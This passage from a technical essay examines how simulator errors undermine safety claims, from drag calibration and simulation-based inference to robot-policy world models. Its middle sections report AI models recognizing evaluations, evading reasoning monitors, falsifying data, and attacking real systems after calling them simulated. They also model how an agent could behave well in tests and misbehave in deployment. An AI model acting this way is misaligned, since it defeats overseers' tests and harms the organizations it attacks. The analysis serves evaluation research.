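$$\text{measured drag} = kv + b(v) + \text{noise},$$

where the discrepancy $b(v)$ is an unknown curve that the engineer estimates together with $k$. Kennedy and O'Hagan modeled it as a Gaussian process, a random curve that is zero on average and whose values at nearby speeds are similar. They illustrated their method with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

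The discrepancy term works well within the range of the data. In the machine example, O'Hagan reports that predictions at an effort of 1.5 become correct and improve with more data. The estimate of $\beta$ also becomes much less certain, as it should, though it still misses the true value. Far outside the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to its average of zero, so the prediction is the same as the calibrated simulator's.

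In the drag example, if $k$ is 3.93, the correction would have to be 332 newtons at speed 30. The misfit at the measured speeds never exceeds 11 newtons, so an engineer who judges the possible discrepancy from that misfit will probably still declare the structure safe. O'Hagan warns that the prediction intervals outside the data are wide but "may still not be wide enough."

The data cannot separate the parameter $k$ from the discrepancy $b(v)$. For any value of $k$, adding $b(v) = 0.5v^2 - kv$ to the simulator's $kv$ gives exactly the real drag. Unlimited measurements at speeds 1 to 10 would determine the total drag at those speeds, but not how much of it to attribute to $kv$.

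Outside knowledge about the error helps. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the machine's true efficiency only when they used realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, the assumptions are that friction has no effect at zero effort and reduces output more and more as effort grows. Even weak knowledge of this kind can be enough for a safety decision. Suppose the engineer knows that each extra meter per second adds at least as much drag as the one before. Drag rises by 9.5 newtons between speeds 9 and 10, so it must rise by at least another 190 newtons by speed 30. Total drag at that speed is then at least 240 newtons, more than the structure can bear.

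This limit holds without any calibrated simulator, but only if the assumption about drag still holds between speeds 10 and 30, where the engineer has no data.

### Checking whether real data look like simulator output

Before relying on a calibrated simulator, engineers can check whether it is able to produce data like the real data. Most of the recent work on these checks comes from simulation-based inference, a family of statistical methods that estimate a simulator's parameters by running it many times and comparing the results with observations.

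*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends checking before fitting whether the simulator's results cover the real data. The engineer draws parameters from the whole range considered plausible and runs the simulator for each. The wrong drag simulator could pass this check. If the engineer considers any $k$ from 0 to 10 plausible, the simulated drag at speed 10 runs from 0 to 100 newtons, and the real value of 50 is in the middle. Every other measurement is also within the simulated range for its speed. The problem appears only when the engineer looks at several speeds together, because no single $k$ fits them all.

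After fitting, the engineer can run a posterior predictive check, which compares the calibrated simulator's output with the real data. The result depends on what the engineer compares. The average drag over the ten speeds is 21.6 newtons in the simulator and 19.3 in reality, which may look close enough. A plot of the errors against speed shows that the simulator overestimates drag at every speed from 1 to 7 and underestimates it from 8 to 10.

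*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) calls posterior predictive checks one of the few diagnostics that are sensitive to a wrong simulator. It adds that a check can also fail because the fitting went wrong, and that passing is not sufficient evidence that the result is valid. Kelly and colleagues describe training a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If the classifier succeeds, the simulator does not reproduce some feature of the real data.

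Some simulator errors can't be detected from the data. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a simulator that adds a fixed offset to the quantity of interest. Similarly, a truck simulator might wrongly assume that an accurate load sensor reads 500 kg too high. Calibration would then set the load 500 kg too low, making the simulated readings match the real ones perfectly. The simulator would pass every test on sensor data but underestimate the truck's braking distance.

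Formal tests of overall fit also don't show whether a simulator's error affects the safety claim, which is what the engineer needs to know. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) points out that realistic simulators are always wrong to some degree. A sensitive enough test will therefore reject any of them, given enough data, and a simulator may pass only because there is too little data to detect its error.

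### Methods that tolerate a wrong simulator

Researchers have also developed methods that give more sensible parameter estimates when the simulator is wrong. Kelly and colleagues sort them into three groups. Some fit only selected features of the data that the simulator can reproduce, some replace the usual measure of misfit with one less sensitive to outliers, and some add an explicit model of the error.

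The methods in the last group can show engineers what to repair. For example, one method allows a separate adjustment for each feature of the data and initially assumes they are all close to zero. If the data push an adjustment far from zero, the simulator probably cannot reproduce that feature.

Ignoring outliers makes sense if they come from faulty sensors, but it is risky in a safety analysis because they may come from the rare conditions that cause failures. If one measurement in 10,000 shows a drag of 450 newtons, a method designed to resist outliers will give it almost no weight. The HAKUTO-R lander's filter similarly rejected correct altitude readings.

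*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) solves a narrower problem: when the simulator is wrong, ordinary confidence intervals can be invalid even for its best-fitting parameter. The paper's method produces valid intervals for that parameter. In the drag example, it would give the engineer a trustworthy interval around 3.93 (or around another value, if the method measures misfit differently), but it would not make the simulator any more accurate at speed 30.

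*MA-SBI* (2026) uses extra information that predicts the simulator's error. In one test on real COVID-19 data, information from a database of government responses to the pandemic explained about 75% of the variation in that error. The method assumes that the extra information predicts the error but not the simulator's own output, and users can test this assumption on data they have. The method seems promising where such information exists, but a relationship learned in ordinary conditions may not hold in rare ones.

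*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) also depends on an assumption about the error, namely that something unmodeled has corrupted the data without changing what the parameters mean. According to *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026), methods that turn better predictions into better parameter estimates are still lacking. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* concludes that no diffusion-based method fully resolves cases where the simulator's structure is wrong.

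### Learning a simulator for the policies it will judge

Many companies keep recalibrating a simulator with data from the system in use. This can correct errors in how the simulator models the current policy, but it may never reveal errors about actions the policy does not take. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* gives the example of a shop that sells out of a product and does not learn whether customers would have bought more. If demand keeps drifting and only a larger order would reveal the change, the total loss from following the simulator grows with the square of time, and recalibrating on the shop's own sales does not help.

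Dann and colleagues propose looking for the simulator's errors deliberately. They describe learning a simulator as a game between two players. One player picks the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real score, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The aim is to find the simulator $\hat w$ that achieves

$$\min_{\hat w} \max_\pi \left|V_w(\pi) - V_{\hat w}(\pi)\right|,$$

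where $w$ is the real world. In practice, they train a neural network to spot differences between real and simulated outcomes, and reward a data-collecting policy for reaching situations where the differences are large. They then retrain the simulator on real data from those situations and repeat the process.

In one test, an agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it downward. Data from random movements rarely include the gap, so the first simulator gets the wind wrong. The method detects this error and collects more data around the gap until the simulator predicts the wind accurately.

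This approach can help even if the simulator's form remains wrong, because it changes which errors the simulator makes. In the drag example, suppose the engineer can measure at speed 30 as well as at speeds 1 to 10, and chooses $k = 12.5$, which minimizes the largest error. The simulator is then worse at low speeds, predicting 125 newtons instead of the true 50 at speed 10. But at speed 30 it predicts 375 newtons, which is enough to show that the structure would fail.

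Dann and colleagues found the same trade-off in one of five control tasks, where a simulated pendulum's average error rose by about 40% while its error in the most sensitive situations fell by more than half. Across all five tasks, ordinary fitting produced errors in sensitive situations that were 1.55 to 2.2 times as large as those from their method. In a separate test on four tasks, they trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. These policies came close to the best possible real performance in all four, while policies from conventionally learned simulators failed in three.

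The "real world" in these experiments was a physics simulator, so the data-collecting policy could explore without breaking anything. On a physical system, the method would steer the system into the situations that its simulator predicts least accurately, which for a car might include skids and near misses. Dann and colleagues prove a guarantee, but they write that "the guarantee is void" without data from every situation that the policies of interest might reach.

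*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* proves that finding such hidden errors requires risking some loss, because if nothing has changed and the untried action is worse, every trial of it loses something. It suggests trying other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period, with a cap on the expected loss. This is sensible for vending machines, the paper's test case. For dangerous systems the cap is less reassuring, because the operator calculates the expected loss with the same simulator whose errors the experiment is meant to find. The engineer in the drag example could more safely put a spare copy of the structure in a wind tunnel and measure the drag at speed 30 directly.

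## Systems that exploit or recognize the simulator

Dann and colleagues deliberately reward a policy for finding situations their simulator gets wrong. Ordinary training can do the same by accident, because benefiting from a simulator error raises a policy's score and developers keep the higher-scoring policy. A system can also widen the gap by recognizing a test and behaving differently in it. In either case, a simulator that is accurate for most systems can be badly wrong about the one people end up using.

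### Why the best simulated score is too good

Suppose 100 policies all truly fail 5% of the time, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the best-looking policy appears to fail only about 2.5% of the time. A developer who picks that policy and reports its estimate understates the true failure rate by about half.

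More runs in the same simulator do not reduce this error, because it comes from the simulator and not from a small sample. After a million more trials, the winner still appears to fail 2.5% of the time. Extra simulated worlds, which guard against lucky draws among many candidates, do not reduce the error either, for the same reason. Trying more policies increases it. With 10,000 candidates the winner appears to fail about 1.1% of the time, and with a million about 0.1%.

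Real candidates differ in quality, so selection usually helps. If the true failure rates also have a standard deviation of one point around 5%, the best of 100 policies appears to fail about 1.5% of the time and truly fails about 3.2% of the time. This is better than the 5% expected from a policy chosen at random, but more than twice the reported rate.

Muratore and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias, and analyze it for domain randomization. Training draws $n$ simulated worlds and picks the policy with the highest average score $\hat J_n(\pi)$ in them. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average over all the worlds that the simulator can draw, then

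$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right] \ge \max_\pi J(\pi).$$

The left side is the score measured in training, on average, and the right side is the best score any policy can really achieve. The inequality holds because the truly best policy is always one of the candidates, so the policy chosen on any sample scores at least as well on that sample as the truly best policy does, and often better.

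For example, suppose a robot has one gait that scores 10 on rough floors and 0 on smooth ones, and another that does the reverse. Half of all floors are rough, so both gaits average 5. If training uses a single floor, the chosen gait always scores 10 on that floor. With two floors the reported score averages 7.5, and with 100 it averages 5.4.

Muratore and colleagues use the bias to decide when to stop training. They train reference policies on fresh sets of simulated worlds, measure how far the candidate policy falls short of them, and stop once the shortfall is small enough. On average, the measured shortfall is at least as large as the true one, so the estimate is conservative. But it measures only how closely the candidate has fitted the worlds it trained in, and cannot detect an error that all the simulated worlds share.

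Scoring the winner in a second, independently built simulator can help with that. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the second gives an unbiased estimate, which in the first example is 5%. Two simulators that share a physics engine probably share many errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would put the winner at about 3.7%, which is still too low. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) instead uses the real robot, adjusting the distribution of simulated worlds according to how well the resulting policies score on it.

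### Policies that use the simulator's bugs

A single software bug can raise a simulated score by any amount, whereas large errors are rare under a bell curve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' accounts of such bugs. In one, a simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked well at typical speeds but accumulated errors at high ones. Simulated swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Another simulator saved computing time by using coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny creatures whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction then threw them upward, which helped them move.

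The case closest to a safety claim is Robert Feldt's attempt in the 1990s to evolve a program for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Evolution almost immediately produced programs with near-perfect scores. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero. The scoring program treated this as a perfectly gentle stop, but a real landing with those forces would have been lethal.

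Trained agents, like evolved ones, find bugs in simulators. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published in 2019, seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it.

A check on ordinary policies can easily miss such bugs. If one policy in a million triggers a bug that hides its crashes, a tester who compares simulated and real results for 100 random policies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a policy. A search through three million random policies has a 95% chance, and real training is even more likely to find one because it builds on any small advantage. So evidence that a simulator is usually accurate cannot support a guarantee for a policy optimized in it. The simulation lemma covers such a policy only if the developer can bound the simulator's error wherever the bugs are.

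AI companies face the same difficulty when they adjust training until a model does well on simulated tests of its behavior. The usual precaution is to keep some tests out of training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that extra alignment training reduced one kind of faulty reasoning on a held-out test. That is better evidence than improvement on the training tasks, but a held-out test by the same designers may miss the same problems.

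### When a system recognizes the test

In 2015 the public learned that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Even perfect laboratory measurements of the exhaust could reveal little about emissions on the road, because the car behaved differently there. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) cites the case as a warning for tests of AI systems.

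If a system fails only when its surroundings look real, its failure rates in tests and in use can differ by the full total variation distance. That distance looked too pessimistic for drones because their policies mostly ignore the differences between simulated and real images, but it is not too pessimistic for a system that acts on them.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize tests. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. That score implies that a model that acted on its guesses could fail at least 42 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. But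 the researchers had asked the models to guess, and a model in the middle of a task might never consider whether it is being tested.

Researchers later measured how often models wrote in their reasoning, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. For its September 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model), OpenAI rebuilt 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use and had two models continue them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra in six artificial settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage.

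| Setting | Model | Share of cases with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding tasks | several models | 0.76% |
| Rebuilt coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Rebuilt coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

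In one of Apollo's settings, a simulated research project on model welfare, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra was often aware of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

How much awareness could distort a result depends on how much of it is silent. Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognizes, and assume that it always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share $h$ of the others, the tester measures

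$$(1-r)\,h.$$

A measured rate of 0.17% means a rate of 0.34% in unrecognized tests if $r$ is 50%, which is not very alarming, but 17% if $r$ is 99%. Stated awareness gives only a lower limit on $r$, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. OpenAI has warned that reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning as training continues. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra also reports that the model can do much more without writing any reasoning.

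OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and says that in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that without a change of course, people should assume that future models in the line always know when they are being tested. The measurements don't show that much, but the assumption is reasonable for anyone who wants a guarantee, because nobody can put an upper limit on how often a model recognizes a test without revealing it.

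Different tests of the same tendency can also give different results. In one test, which gives a model a very difficult or impossible task, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. OpenAI's system card reports far more reasoning about grading and oversight in what appears to be the same test than in the rebuilt coding tasks. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on other simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior.

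### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

The opposite mistake, treating a real environment as simulated, has already caused harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond these three and a fourth it had already identified. In all four, evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these from the UK AISI incident of the same summer, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

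Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September, at least in its simple form. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. The investigators edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from those points. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let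 it continue the task.

In another case, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was looking at a full replica of the internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. In a different case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that it was allowed to attack the company.

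The behavior in these incidents can cause real failures that ordinary tests miss, because a model may mistake a real task for a simulation. Suppose a model does harm in 30% of the tasks it believes are simulated and in none that it believes are real. If it mistakes one real task in 1,000 for a simulation, it does harm in 300 of every million real tasks. A tester who dismisses the 30% because "the model knew it was only a test" would estimate the real rate as zero.

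Anthropic then rebuilt the situation in simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described some part of the situation as fake. This time the models were right, so the experiment cannot show whether a model does harm only in actual simulations or calls any situation a simulation when convenient. It is also hard to estimate real-world rates from these results, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real tasks create such conditions.

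Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so such a situation had zero probability under the test distribution.

### When hidden tests constrain behavior

If a system cannot tell tests from real use at all, even a badly motivated one has a reason to behave, since any misbehavior might happen in a test. Tewolde and colleagues model this as a decision under imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets things it once knew. The agent faces the same choice in every test and in real use, and cannot tell whether it is being tested or whether it has faced the choice before.

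In their simplest example, the agent chooses between good and bad behavior. A tester runs a first test with probability 4/5, and if the agent passes, runs a second with probability 4/5. One bad action in a test ends the game with a reward of 0. In real use the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability $p$ each time, its expected reward is

$$(0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p^2)(10 - 9p).$$

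The first bracket is the chance that the agent reaches real use, which comes after zero, one or two tests, and the second is its expected reward there. Their product is largest at a $p$ of about 0.55, where it is 2.43, compared with 2 for always behaving badly and 1 for always behaving well. At that $p$, the agent misbehaves in real use in about 22% of cases, because it often fails a test before getting there. An agent that could recognize the tests would pass them all and then misbehave every time in real use.

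*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that a single agent that remembers everything never does strictly better by acting at random, however little it can observe. In the example above, the best strategy is random, so a model that included uncertainty but not forgetting would get the agent's behavior wrong.

More tests constrain the agent further. If the tester always runs $n$ tests, and real use pays $b$ for bad behavior and $g$ for good, the agent's expected reward is $p^n\left(b-(b-g)p\right)$. This is largest at $p = 1$ whenever

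$$n \ge \frac{b}{g} - 1.$$

If the agent's reward is 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well, nine tests are enough to make it behave well every time. If the reward for misbehaving is 1,000 times the reward for behaving well, it takes 999 tests. If the agent gets no reward for behaving well, no number of tests will make it behave well every time, but nine would still cut the chance of misbehavior in real use to about 4%. Tewolde and colleagues distinguish these two benefits of testing as disciplining an agent that might misbehave and screening out one that does.

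Both benefits disappear in any situation that occurs in use but never in tests, because the agent can distinguish it from a test. If 1% of real tasks contain some detail that no test has reproduced, an agent can behave perfectly through any number of tests and misbehave in that 1%. Tewolde and colleagues also allow for several kinds of test, such as city and highway driving. An agent might then behave well in one kind of situation only to get the chance to misbehave in another.

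*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) discusses two objections to assuming that an agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. The first is that consciousness cannot be simulated, so a conscious agent would know that it was real. The paper replies that this does not apply to the AI agents it considers. It gives more weight to the second objection, that a capable agent could always run some randomly chosen experiment that exposes the simulation, but argues that tests can be indistinguishable from reality under at least some conditions. The ability to experiment also does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Anthropic's research model ran many such experiments on the real internet and still reached the wrong answer, and this mistake made it more dangerous.

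The theory describes an agent that weighs its rewards consistently across tests and real use, which current models do not clearly do. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence suggested the harm was real, which looks more like fixation on the task than a calculation about the chance of detection. The theory's results are a better guide to what tests could achieve against a calculating system than to how today's models behave.

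### Making tests harder to recognize

Designers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, and they can fix many of the giveaways. One that Anthropic mentions is that other language models write the human messages in its simulated scenarios, which a tested model may notice. But the tested models also improve, so a test that one model mistakes for real use may not fool its successor. Realistic tests must also stay harmless, which is difficult because the easiest way to make a simulated internet convincing is to connect it to the real internet.

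OpenAI rebuilt coding tasks from real use by keeping each original conversation, having the new model write the next turn, and simulating tool responses with another language model. To check realism, it showed an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original and rebuilt versions of a task and asked which was real. The older model picked the rebuilt version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

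That is a good result, although a more capable model might notice more than the judge did. OpenAI also found that models reasoned about grading and monitoring roughly as often in the rebuilt tasks as in real use. A narrower measure is less reassuring, since GPT-6 Astra stated that it might be in a test about 13 times as often as the models in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that those were different models, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

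The method is probably most useful for comparing models. GPT-6 Astra did something seriously objectionable, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of the 54,218 tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had stated awareness, the reduction was 57%. So stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

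Neither model took an action in the highest severity category, which covers steps in a broader misaligned plan. By the formula for clean tests, this supports an upper limit of about one such action in 18,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. The limit applies only to tasks like those OpenAI's employees had given earlier models, and only to misbehavior the monitor can detect. People will give a more capable model new kinds of tasks that don't appear in past use.

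*LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (Jake Cannell, 2022) proposes raising AI agents inside a simulated world, or "simbox", that hides the existence of our world rather than imitating it. Its inhabitants might live at a medieval level of technology, with no computers and no books that mention them. An agent that has never heard of computers would find it hard to suspect that it lives in one, so its designers could watch how it treats others when it has no reason to pretend.

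This rules out testing any model trained on internet data, because that data describes computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Developers would have to train new agents on filtered data and, much as in Kalai's proposal, carry over the training method rather than the agents. They also could not observe failures that depend on modern technology, such as attacks on computer networks.

A simbox also lacks the disciplining effect of hidden tests, which works only if real use looks like a test. Our world looks nothing like a medieval village, so an agent moved from one to the other would know at once that its situation had changed. A simbox could provide evidence about how an agent behaves when it does not suspect a test, but that evidence applies to real use only if the agent's character does not change when it discovers that its world was artificial.

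## Measuring the gap with paired trials

Engineers can measure the gap directly with paired trials, running the same test case once in the simulator and once in the real world. Real runs are expensive, so most studies have enough to show whether a simulator is useful for comparing systems, but far too few to check a claim about rare failures.

### A pedestrian in simulation and on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and unusually clear paired trial. A self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The researchers built a digital copy of a test track in California and simulated 1,294 versions of this scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the center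 of the car came within 2.5 m of the center of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of the simulations. The researchers then picked seven versions and tested them in 23 runs on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Upper limit on the unsafe share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
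| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 89% |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 | 39% |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 45% |

On the track, 62.5% of runs of the versions that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and 93.3% of runs of the versions that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulator was good at identifying dangerous situations, which is mainly what the team wanted it for.

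The trials are much weaker evidence of how often the car fails. With one unsafe run in 15, the real failure rate for the safe versions could be as high as 28%, and that limit applies only to further runs of these hand-picked versions. About 98% of the simulated versions were safe, so if one in 15 of those were unsafe in reality, the overall failure rate would be nearly 8% instead of 2%. The true rate is probably lower, because the team deliberately included versions close to the unsafe ones. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, they would have needed 2,995 runs with no failures. At their pace of about 25 runs in half a day, that would have taken about 60 working days.

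One real run per version would also have been misleading. In one narrowly safe version, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian. On the track, the real car came within 1.94 m in the first run, then stayed 6.36 m and 5.73 m away in two repeat runs.

Fremont and colleagues also compared the real and simulated cars' paths using the Skorokhod distance, the largest mismatch between two paths in position or timing. A detour of 1 m and a delay of 1 second both count as 1. If this distance has a known upper limit, a large enough safety margin in simulation guarantees safety in reality. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. With a mismatch of 5 m, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 m away to guarantee a real distance of 2.5 m, but it came closer than that in all seven versions. Fremont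 and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

### Ranking systems correctly

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on its purpose. To choose between systems, engineers only need it to rank them correctly. To plan around a system's performance, they need it to predict the average success rate. A safety guarantee requires accurate failure rates, even when failures are rare.

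A simulator that ranks systems perfectly can still be too inaccurate to support a guarantee. Suppose three cars crash on one, two and four of every 10,000 real trips, respectively, and the simulator predicts one, two and four crashes per million trips. The simulated rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, but each is 100 times too low.

Early simulators struggled even to rank policies by their real-world performance. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a real room into a popular simulator and ran nine navigation policies on the same routes in both, for 810 runs in all. Nearly all of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means the rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation.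 One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, so the policies had learned shortcuts the real robot couldn't take.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings and kept the one with the highest correlation, 0.844, which had sliding switched off. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose and scored the settings on the same nine policies. The chosen settings also had no random error in the robot's movements, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. The researchers suspect that they simulated the wrong kind of random error.

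Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, explicitly aimed to rank policies correctly. Their simulator, SIMPLER, puts photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copies real textures onto them. For six policies on one robot, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.924 over three kinds of task.

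They also proposed a measure that counts large ranking mistakes more heavily than small ones, the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,w_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 78% and 30% of the time. The measure is 0.013 if the simulator swaps the first two and 0.32 if it swaps the last two. The ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the first mistake would hardly matter to someone choosing a policy.

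Some learned world models, which generate video of the likely results of a robot's actions, now rank policies well. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The model ranked the versions accurately. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt one policy's performance most, followed by a new background and then stray toys on the table. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper on another learned world model, reports a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. That test was easier in one respect, because the world model received each policy's actions ready-made and the policies never had to react to generated video. Conventional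 simulators can do about as well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with the results of 752 real attempts to pick up objects.

### Predicting success and failure rates

A simulator can rank policies well and still get their success rates wrong. DeepMind's video model predicted success rates that were lower than the real ones. In a test of SIMPLER with three policies that opened and closed drawers, the simulated and real success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points on average, even with SIMPLER's best settings.

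The real rates are also uncertain. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 for a learned world model, based on 20 real trials per policy. If a policy succeeds in half of 20 trials, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. DeepMind's study averaged about 200 real trials per policy. But even 200 trials without a failure would only show that a policy fails less than about 1.5% of the time.

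Learned simulators have particular trouble simulating failures, probably because the recordings they learn from mostly show robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that was prompted to show a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but generated a video of the robot lifting it.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this optimism by comparing world models with a conventional simulator in 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. Based on the line fitted to the baseline results, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own model reduces the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, so its overall bias is less than half a point. But with errors of this size, a policy that fails 2% of the time could easily appear to fail 9% of the time, or not to fail at all.

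Training on more recordings of failures may not solve the problem. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that this made a model 12.4 percentage points less optimistic, but the model also gave lower ratings to actions that succeed. A developer who looked only at the average bias would see a clear improvement.

A simulator can also predict the right number of failures but the wrong kinds. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies fail in the same way in seven learned world models as in a reference environment, which was a conventional simulator for most tasks and a real humanoid robot for two. They separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On a set of two-armed tasks, the predicted frequencies of these failures were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points,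 depending on the world model. Even the model that best tracked overall success was poor at predicting at which stage of a task each policy tends to fail.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In 95.2% of the comparisons on two-armed tasks, the world models understated the change in success rate. An engineer who used such a model to decide where a robot can safely work would probably set the limits too wide.

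DeepMind's team used its video model to look for unsafe robot behavior. They added hazards to images of real scenes, generated videos from them, and reproduced some of the unsafe behavior on real robots. A failure confirmed on a real robot is useful evidence even if the simulator gets its frequency wrong.

### Possible outcomes and their frequencies

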